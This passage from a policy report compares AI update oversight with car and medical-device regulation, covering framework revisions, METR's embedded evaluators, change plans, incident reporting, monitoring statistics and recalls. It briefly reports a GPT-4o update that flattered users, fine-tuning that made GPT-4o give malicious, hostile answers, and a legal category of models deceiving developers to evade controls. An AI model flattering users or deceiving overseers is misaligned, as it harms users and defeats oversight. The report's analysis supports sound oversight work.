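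A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what followed from a test result. Replacing "must" with "may" would qualify. Zhu then looked for each material change in the developer's explanation of that revision. If the explanation identified the commitment, or its general class, and the direction of the change, the change was announced. If it mentioned the commitment or its class but did not reveal how it had changed, the change was partially announced. Everything else was silent. With $M$ material changes, of which $P$ are partially announced and $S$ are silent, there are two possible rates:

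$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S+P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Eight of the revisions came with some explanation and could be scored. (xAI explained none of its four.)

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
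| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** |

The lenient rate for all eight is 30%. It is safer to quote than the strict rate, which also counts explanations that pointed readers to roughly the right place.

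Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI substantially speeding up research, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version replaced the figure and dates with a reference to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, but its twelve-item changelog omitted this change. Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 loosened some commitments, but did not disclose that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

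Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not fully announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments. If those are included, the share falls to a little under half of all material changes.

Zhu was the only human to code the changes. Claude models helped with the first round and did all the independent checks, and the checking models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same items. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general finding still stands.

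An auditor who checks a developer against the current text of its framework will not notice that the developer promised more last year. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic already comes close when it publishes a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. It has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the revision to 3.0. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file without changing its web address or version label, and two of those replacements were material.

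### Regulating companies instead of models

If the procedures matter this much, the law could begin by deciding which companies to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying frontier AI rules to any business that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, whatever the properties of its models.

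Much of their case rests on the failings of thresholds for training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models largely because it used more computing power to think before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in a recent Californian bill. Training compute is also hard to calculate. A regulator would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or computing power used to generate training data. If a model kept learning after release, all the computing power used to run it might count as training.

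Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the regulator look at the developer's activities as a whole, including those not tied to a particular model, such as how it protects valuable research secrets or stops an insider from sabotaging its safety systems. US law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly. The approach would also cover risks that arise during training, before there is a released version to review.

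Rules that cover the company rather than a particular model suit updates well, because a developer could not escape them by arguing that a change was too small to create a new model or that only the system prompt had changed.

But spending is also a proxy. A small firm that cheaply trains the safeguards out of a published model would fall far below any spending threshold. A large firm might divide its spending among subsidiaries unless the law counted their spending together. Supervising a whole company also takes more expertise than checking a number, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves cite the government's shortage of technical staff as a reason to doubt it could keep compute thresholds up to date.

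A more basic objection is that a well-run company can release a harmful update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o after what it considered a normal review. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses should keep some role. Regulation 156 already combines rules about the company with rules about the product, since it certifies the company and still requires a test of the vehicle.

### METR's access to Anthropic

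Supervision of a company works only if the supervisor can see what happens inside it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it followed its safety practices. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The team has six people, with company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact sensitive information.

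This kind of access could matter a great deal for updates. An outsider working in OpenAI's offices might have heard the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release.

The redaction rule had its first large test within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it.

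A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic declined to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Carmakers keep secrets too, and Regulation 156 requires authorities to treat them as confidential, but the authorities that see those secrets are public bodies with the power to refuse approval.

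METR has no such power. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September before the team had started, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff, was not independent enough, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The point about authority is the strongest. More staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would help, but an evaluator that depends on an invitation cannot do the job of an authority that can withdraw a certificate. Six people also could not look closely at every change to a prompt or classifier, so they would have to work from samples and the company's own records.

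### Change plans for medical devices

Unlike these arrangements, a predetermined change control plan settles in advance what a company may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses these plans for medical devices. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together. The manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

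An earlier FDA framework, which Ferrario and Hatherley summarise, had two parts, one listing the expected changes and the other describing how the manufacturer would control them. The current guidance divides a plan into three:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists specific changes, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner, and the effect it expects from each.
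- **Modification protocol.** For every change, the manufacturer sets out what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The manufacturer does not release a new version that fails its tests. The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use it to turn software that measures the heart into software that looks for tumours. Changing the plan itself generally requires another application.

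Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The program guides nurses and other non-specialists in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's rule for this class of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol must identify how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and contain the measurements and pass marks for testing smaller changes. Such a protocol is feasible because the program has one job. Specialists can judge whether the pictures that nurses take with the old and new versions are good enough for a diagnosis.

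The EU AI Act has a looser version. It exempts changes to a high-risk system from a new conformity assessment if the provider planned them in the original one. For systems that keep learning after release, it expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A hospital system could therefore retrain on new patients' data every month without a new assessment, if the provider had described the retraining and how the system would stay compliant.

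The Act does not require a plan with the three parts of the American one, or set margins for the tests. A provider that assesses its own system also approves its own plan, so a vague plan ("we will retrain periodically to improve performance") might cover almost any change. The provision would be much stronger if someone outside the company had to agree that the plan was specific enough that an update could violate it.

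### A sample plan for a monthly update

The table shows a possible pre-approved change plan for a general chatbot whose developer trains it a little further each month. The numbers are illustrative. The developer would submit the plan with a full assessment of the starting version, perhaps to the EU's AI Office or a future national regulator.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Further training on listed kinds of data, to improve writing style, factual accuracy and the following of instructions |
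| Baseline | The last version that had a full assessment |
| Harmful requests | Refusals at most 1 percentage point below the baseline overall, and at most 2 points below it in any severe category |
| Harmless requests | Refusals at most 1 point above the baseline |
| Flattery | Approval of plainly bad ideas at most 2 points above the baseline |
| Dangerous capabilities | Scores on cyberattack and biology tests at most 3 points above the baseline |
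| Human review | Open-ended testing by people outside the training team, with a written answer to every objection before release |
| First release | 1% of users for 48 hours |
| Rollback | A result outside any margin in live use, or a serious incident that the update may have caused |
| Exclusions | New tools, memory features, reward signals or groups of users, and longer tasks without supervision |
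| Expiry | A new full assessment after six updates |

Unlike most product standards, the limit on dangerous capabilities sets a maximum, so an update can fail by making the model too good at something. The safeguards in the original assessment were adequate for the model's abilities at the time. If an update makes the model much better at finding security flaws, somebody has to check that those safeguards are still adequate.

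The plan also has to specify how sure the developer must be that an update stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is a one-point drop in the share of harmful requests refused, and the baseline version refuses 98% in testing while the update refuses 97.5%. With 2,000 test prompts for each version, the true drop could plausibly be as large as 1.3 points, so the update should fail. With 10,000 prompts for each, the plausible maximum is about 0.8 points, so it should pass. If the plan required only that the measured drop be below one point, an update could pass on a test too small to rule out a larger drop.

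A team whose update fails will reasonably adjust it and try again, but each new test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, a team that tests ten has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. The developer should therefore log every attempt and test the final version on prompts the team has not used before.

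Releasing an update to only 1% of users for the first 48 hours limits the damage if the update is bad, though on a service as large as ChatGPT was in April 2025, it could still reach about five million people. The developer needs to keep the old version running alongside the new one and name one person who can order a rollback without calling a meeting. It also needs to measure the right things during those 48 hours, which OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not do.

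Under this plan, the GPT-4o update would have gone to ordinary review, because the plan excludes new reward signals such as the one based on users' ratings. But that exclusion is easy to write in hindsight. A plan written in early 2025 might well have treated the ratings as one more source of feedback and allowed them.

### Whether developers can predict the effects of training

The maker of an ultrasound program can list most of what retraining might change, because the program does so little. But training a language model on one kind of task can change how it behaves on seemingly unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, and it also gave malicious advice or expressed hostility to humans in about a fifth of its answers to a set of unrelated questions. Few people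 writing a change plan for a coding update would have thought to include those questions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish while the company is still training it. So on current evidence, no developer could honestly write the FDA's third part, the impact assessment, for every kind of further training.

A plan can work without a full forecast if its tests catch what the forecast misses. The developer does not need to know why an update made the model more flattering, as long as it measures flattery before release. The difficulty is then choosing the tests, because an update can have effects that nobody thought to test for. The outside reviewers and the small first release are meant to find some of these effects, and the six-update limit caps how long an unnoticed problem can build up before a wider assessment.

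Advance approval could sensibly start with changes that are expected to have no effect on behaviour, such as moving a model to a new type of chip or replacing the software that serves it. The developer can test that prediction directly by comparing the model's answers before and after the change. Changes to a single-purpose classifier could come next, with tests of what it blocks and what it blocks by mistake. Monthly training would come last, and only for developers that had shown they understood their own methods.

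A developer could show this by recording forecasts before each update. For every measurement in the plan, it would give a range that it expects to contain the real result nine times out of ten. With 20 measurements and six updates, it would make 120 forecasts, and about 108 should be right. The ranges would have to be narrower than the plan's margins, or the developer could succeed by making them wide enough to contain almost any result. If only 80 results fell inside their ranges, the regulator would have good reason to end the plan and go back to assessing each update separately.

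## Monitoring each version in use

Monitoring a product in public use can catch problems that pre-release tests missed. When the software keeps changing, the evidence from monitoring is hard to use unless it shows which version was running and how much people had used that version.

### UN Regulation 185

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 approved its first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions with the same technical requirements. Regulation 185 uses type approval under the 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate 1998 treaty, whose members include countries without type approval. Twelve members, including the United States, China, Japan and the EU, voted for Regulation 26 and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

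A manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. It also needs a safety case showing that the particular driving system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the standard as driving at least as well as a competent human. After sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars and reporting on them, and each car must store safety-relevant data.

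Monitoring lets the authority compare the safety case with what happens on the road. Suppose a company argued that its cars would need to make an emergency stop about once every 50,000 miles, but they actually make one every 5,000. The authority would know that part of the safety case was wrong, even if nobody had crashed.

The rules call a reportable event an "occurrence". The most serious, called critical occurrences, are mainly crashes. The draft guidance links them to the triggers of the car's crash recorder and to how sharply the car's speed changed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that the European Commission proposed guidance letting manufacturers set their own speed-change threshold for buses and larger trucks. The draft guidance also covers cars that drive outside their operational design domain, cars that fail to reach a safe state when they should,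 and problems with maintenance and repair.

Manufacturers report to the approval authority, using one template for short-term reports and another for periodic ones, according to a status note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Under the EU's own 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, for example, a manufacturer must notify the authorities of a safety-critical occurrence without delay, report within a month any other problem it has to fix, and submit a general report every year. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but could conclude that no change is necessary.

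Governments were already trying to fix the monitoring rules in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, longer report templates and an explicit link from findings to a review of the approval. Britain's list of drafting problems includes a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and templates that classify damage in conflicting ways. These problems matter for statistics because if two manufacturers count different kinds of damage as critical, nobody can use their reports to compare the safety of their cars.

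Regulation 185 does not yet bind anyone. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the objection period in the United Nations notice runs until the end of January 2027. The working groups plan to have the guidance adopted in March, so the first applicants may have to start without it. The global technical regulation also needs to be put into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin this process, but can decline if it gives WP.29 its reasons in writing.

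### The US Standing General Order

The United States has had a working reporting system since 2021, though it covers only crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires 106 named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in certain conditions, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

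NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets two deadlines. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a report due on the fifteenth of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated car struck something, or if no other vehicle was involved. NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial reports a year.

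The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA defines broadly. A newspaper article, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it. The company therefore can't delay its report while it works out whether its software was to blame.

But a company can report only the crashes it learns about. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that collection to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to find crashes whenever they have the technical means. In May 2026, NHTSA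 kept its definition of notice unchanged.

Poor detection can also make a company's record look better. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. Comparing the two totals would penalize the company that monitors its cars more closely.

The report form has a field for the "automation feature version", which can be a trade name or some other designator. A trade name can stay the same through many software updates, so it may not identify the software running during the crash. The company can also ask NHTSA to keep this field confidential, along with the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

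Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. If one company reports 40 crashes and another reports 10, the first may have driven ten times as far. Several commenters asked for more information of this kind, and NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026) explains why the agency refused. The agency regards the order as an early warning system for defects, not as a scorecard, and can demand mileage when it opens an investigation. A good description of one crash can reveal a defect without mileage, but crash reports alone are a poor way to tell whether last month's update made the cars worse.

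NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work. The order therefore does not cover cases where a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, as some of Waymo's did in 2025. The current order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an in-use regulation scheme that lets the government demand information from the companies behind self-driving vehicles, fine them, and suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

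### Incident reports for AI models

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to apply from January 2027, also require incident reporting.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
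|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |
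| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The European definition is much wider than SB 53's. It includes serious harm to one person's mental or physical health that the model led to directly or indirectly. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The second is a developer losing control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The third is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, with the same result.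 The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's final text largely follows SB 53's definitions.

Suppose a chatbot praises a user for stopping a heart medicine, and the user dies. Under the European code, the company would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved. In California, it would probably not have to report the death, since no one lost control of the model and only one person died.

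Even the European code requires the company to form a view on causation, because it must report if it knows of a causal link or suspects one with reasonable likelihood. NHTSA deliberately chose criteria, such as whether an airbag deployed, that spare companies from subjective judgements about what to report. An AI rule could borrow NHTSA's idea of notice and require a report whenever a lawsuit, complaint or news story alleges that a model contributed to a death. The regulator would receive some baseless reports, but it would not depend on the company's opinion of its own product.

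None of the three rules requires much information about versions. A report under the European code must identify the model involved, but the code doesn't require the dated snapshot or the system prompt and classifiers in use that day. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. If a user was harmed in late April 2025, "GPT-4o" and a date would not be enough for the regulator to determine whether that person had the flattering version, because OpenAI's rollout and its reversal each took about a day.

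They also leave out exposure, meaning how much people used the version. Ten incidents in a million conversations call for a very different response from ten in a billion. This is the easiest gap in the scheme to fill, because providers already count requests for billing and capacity planning. A monthly total for each version would take little extra work and would reveal nothing about individual users.

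### How much use it takes

Suppose each use of a product has the same small probability $p$ of causing a certain harm, and the uses are independent. The chance that $n$ uses pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a version has been used n times without harm, its rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 uses without harm, for instance, the rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000.

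About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving system has a lower death rate, a company needs $3 / (1.2 \times 10^{-8})$, or 250 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 200 million miles a year, so this takes 15 months. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, or two years, even if the fleet is very safe and was merely unlucky.

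Good systems often fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as the average would be expected to have 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of having none. The standard in Regulation 185 is even stricter, because a competent and careful driver presumably kills fewer people than the average, which includes drunk drivers.

All this assumes that the software stays the same for 15 months. If the company updates it every month, each version drives about 16.7 million miles, which is only enough to show that its death rate is below 18 per 100 million miles. That limit is 15 times the human average, so the company can't show that any single version is as safe as human drivers.

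More common events reveal a change in safety sooner. If a type of minor crash happens once in a million miles, three million miles without one are enough to show an improvement, and the fleet drives that far in less than six days. The Commission has also studied indicators that could appear before any crash, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from ordinary driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means the measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This indicator is useful, but an update could lengthen following distances and still make the car worse at recognising a child behind a parked van. The company therefore has to keep checking that changes in the indicator correspond to changes in deaths.

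Suppose a chatbot causes a certain harm once in 10 million conversations. To show that a new version causes it less often, the company needs 30 million conversations without that harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Even if each had only one conversation a week, it would reach 30 million conversations in about ten hours.

That holds only if the company sees every harm. If it detects a share $d$ of them, it is really measuring a rate of $p \times d$, so the bound becomes

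$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

At 10% detection, the company needs 300 million conversations. On the same assumption about ChatGPT, this takes a little over four days, compared with 15 months for the cars. The company can make up for poor detection with more conversations, provided it knows how poor its detection is. If it assumes 10% and the true figure is 0.1%, 300 million conversations with nothing detected only show a rate below one in 100,000, a limit a hundred times higher than the company believes.

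Carmakers and AI providers have nearly opposite monitoring problems. A fatal crash is hard to miss for long, though Ford took a month to hear of one. However, a fleet drives too few miles between updates to test each version. AI services get enough use to test a version within days, but their providers know very little about what happens to people after they stop using the service.

The formula has other limits that more data doesn't remove. A fleet that drives all summer in Phoenix provides no evidence about how it handles snow, and conversations in English provide little about how a model behaves in Swahili. The uses are also not really independent, since one person who finds a way around a model's safeguards can post it online for thousands of others. For a harm that society can't accept even once, such as serious help with a biological weapon, the company has to look for the capability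 before release instead of waiting for events.

### Finding harm in conversations

A company can estimate its detection rate by planting known cases. Testers hold conversations that a careful reviewer would class as harmful, mix them into normal traffic, and count how many the monitoring system flags. If it flags 30 out of 300, the detection rate is around 10%, though it could plausibly be as low as 7%. A cautious company would use 7%, which raises the 300 million conversations to about 430 million.

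Planted cases are probably easier to catch than real ones, because testers write what they already recognise as harmful. Another method compares two separate sources of reports. Suppose a classifier finds 40 harmful conversations, users complain about 20, and four appear in both groups. The classifier caught 20% of the conversations users complained about, so the 40 it found suggest a total of about 200. This estimate is sound if the two sources miss cases independently, but they may well not when the harm is flattery. A user whom the chatbot has persuaded that he is a prophet won't complain, and a classifier looking for hostile or dangerous text may not flag the conversation either. When both sources miss the same cases, the true total is higher than the estimate.

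Some harms leave no sign in the chatbot conversation. For example, a person may stop taking a medicine weeks after the chat in which the idea came up. Car crashes leave damaged cars, insurance claims and police reports, and NHTSA checks companies' reporting against these police reports, news stories and complaints. An AI regulator has no comparable records, though coroners and hospitals could start creating them by noting when a chatbot seems to have played a part.

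Reading conversations more thoroughly would help, but privacy concerns limit it. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes. European data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for processing such material and to use no more of it than necessary, with stricter rules for health data. Many providers delete business customers' conversations within weeks, and some contracts forbid them to store any. If a model's weights are published, the developer may see no conversations, because the model runs on other people's computers.

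Automated screening reduces the amount that humans read, but can still leave them with a lot. A classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 10,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations, while the harm in the example would occur about once. Reviewers would have to read about 10,000 private conversations to find it. The company could reduce that reading by making the classifier less sensitive, but $d$ would fall.

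In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations and groups them by subject, so that analysts see patterns rather than individual chats. Clio leaves out small groups to protect privacy, so it can help spot a common problem, such as a surge in flattery, but is nearly useless for detecting an event that happens once in 10 million conversations. Researchers could also recruit a panel of volunteers who agree to let them read their conversations and ask weeks later how things turned out. This would reveal delayed harm, but even a panel of 100,000 people would rarely contain a very rare case.

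Publishing an incident is less of a problem than finding it. When NHTSA publishes crash reports, it withholds the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and gives the month of the crash but not the day. An AI regulator could similarly publish the model version, the month and the type of harm, but withhold the conversation.

### Staged release and comparison between versions

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update. It also allows a fair comparison between the old and new versions if the company randomly chooses who gets the update, because both groups then use the product during the same week, with the same news and school holidays. A carmaker can do this too by sending an update to a random half of its cars in each city.

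Staged release is good at catching common faults. Suppose users of the old version complain about dangerous advice in ten out of every million conversations, and the new version doubles this rate. The company needs roughly a million conversations on the new version for an 80% chance of noticing the increase. A 1% release on a service with 500 million weekly conversations reaches that number in about a day and a half. If the rate instead doubles from one to two in every 10 million, the company needs about 100 million conversations, which takes more than four months at 1%. If the company detects only 10% of cases, it takes almost four years. A two-day trial therefore can't reassure a company about harms this rare. For that, it has to keep comparing the versions after everyone has the new one.

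Comparison does have one great advantage over counting. The company can find out whether harm has gone up without knowing its detection rate, as long as that rate is the same for both versions:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}} \times d}{p_{\text{old}} \times d} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

An update can change how much harm users report. Suppose a new version doubles the true rate of harmful advice from 10 to 20 per million conversations. It is also more charming, so the share of affected users who complain falls from 10% to 5%. The company gets one complaint per million conversations from each version and concludes that nothing has changed. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had a similar problem because it relied on the reactions of users whom the model was flattering. The comparison needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on whether users are happy, such as grades from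 reviewers who judge a random sample of answers without knowing which version produced them.

Outsiders can rarely make these comparisons. For cars, the Standing General Order requires neither the exact software version nor the miles driven on it.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

If every update wiped out the existing evidence, the company with 4,000 cars would always be back at 18 deaths per 100 million miles. If no update did, it could replace the whole driving system and keep its old safety record. A sensible rule has to be somewhere in between, and one way to write it is to count each old mile as a fraction $a$ of a new one:

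$$p \approx \frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + a\,n_{\text{old}}}$$

The table applies this to a new version that drove 16.7 million miles in one month, after an old version that drove 200 million. Neither had a fatal crash.

| Weight on old miles | Miles that count | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 million | 18 |
| 0.5 | 117 million | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 197 million | 1.5 |
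| 1 | 217 million | 1.4 |

The result depends almost entirely on the weight $a$, and the new version hasn't driven far enough for its crash data to show what $a$ should be. Whoever sets the weight has to justify it by what the update changed. It might be close to 1 for a corrected map label and far lower for a retrained end-to-end driving model.

The discounts also compound. If the company updates every month and each update reduces the weight of all earlier miles by 10%, the fleet's total never exceeds ten months' worth, or 167 million miles, however many years it drives. The bound therefore never falls below 1.8, and the company can never show that it beats the human average. To show that, it would need a discount below about 7% per update, a fleet of more than 6,000 cars, or fewer updates. A regulator could apply this trade-off by requiring companies that update frequently to show that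 each change is small.

Replaying old data is the best way to show that evidence about an old version still applies to a new one. A carmaker can run the new software on recordings from the old fleet and see where it would have acted differently. An AI company can send the new model any stored prompts it is allowed to keep. If 98% of the answers to 30 million prompts are the same in substance, the old evidence still applies fairly well to those, and reviewers can concentrate on the 600,000 that differ. Another program has to compare the answers by meaning, because a language model seldom words an answer the same way twice.

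Replay becomes less reliable once the new version acts differently from the old one. If the new software brakes earlier, the driver behind would react, and the rest of the recording no longer applies. If the new model gives a colder answer, the user might press harder or leave. So replay works best for single decisions and short exchanges. For long conversations and agents that work for hours, it provides weaker evidence, and the company has to rely more on observing the new version in use.

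## Recalls and withdrawals

When monitoring shows that a product on the market is dangerous, someone has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to act on, and later whether the repair worked. American vehicle law handles these decisions through recalls. American AI companies have no duty to recall a faulty model, but they can withdraw a version voluntarily, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In June 2026, the US government used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend two models within a day.

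### How a US vehicle recall works

A manufacturer must recall a vehicle that fails a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Engineers can usually measure whether a car meets a standard, but deciding whether it has a safety defect takes judgement. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, and that any more than a trivial number can be significant. Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, explains that the agency considers what the component is, how much safe driving depends on it, how it failed and how often. A few steering failures can therefore amount to a safety defect even though thousands of frozen radio screens may not.

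A manufacturer that decides a safety defect exists must report it to NHTSA within five working days. In June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo decided on a Monday to recall its cars and filed its report that Friday. NHTSA publishes these reports, which describe the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. The manufacturer must also write to owners by first-class mail, normally within 60 days, and repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its value.

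The company must then send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, as the agency reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In an ordinary recall, these reports mostly show how many owners have brought their cars in.

NHTSA can also check whether a remedy works by opening an investigation called a recall query and asking the manufacturer for data. It can demand a new or wider recall if the remedy fell short. If a manufacturer refuses to recall a vehicle, NHTSA can order a recall after giving the company a chance to present its case. The company can fight the order in federal court, where the government has to prove that the defect exists. Such orders are rare, and manufacturers begin almost all recalls themselves.

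### Recalls by over-the-air update

Raviv counts five over-the-air recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024. Those in 2024 covered 6,769,773 vehicles, nearly a quarter of all vehicles recalled that year.

Bryant Walker Smith argues in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that updating a car's software to fix a safety problem is a recall, even if the car never goes back to a workshop. Some people object to using the word this way, but Smith says the legal duty depends on the danger and not on the method of repair. An update that improves the radio, or makes a reasonably safe system even safer, is not a recall. Smith calls repairs by download "virtual recalls" and repairs in a workshop "physical recalls". He adds that an easy repair does not make the original fault any less serious.

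Smith expects virtual recalls to reach nearly every car, whereas physical recalls normally leave many cars unrepaired because their owners never bring them in. He concedes that posting a letter about a repair that has already happened may be "a tad anachronistic".

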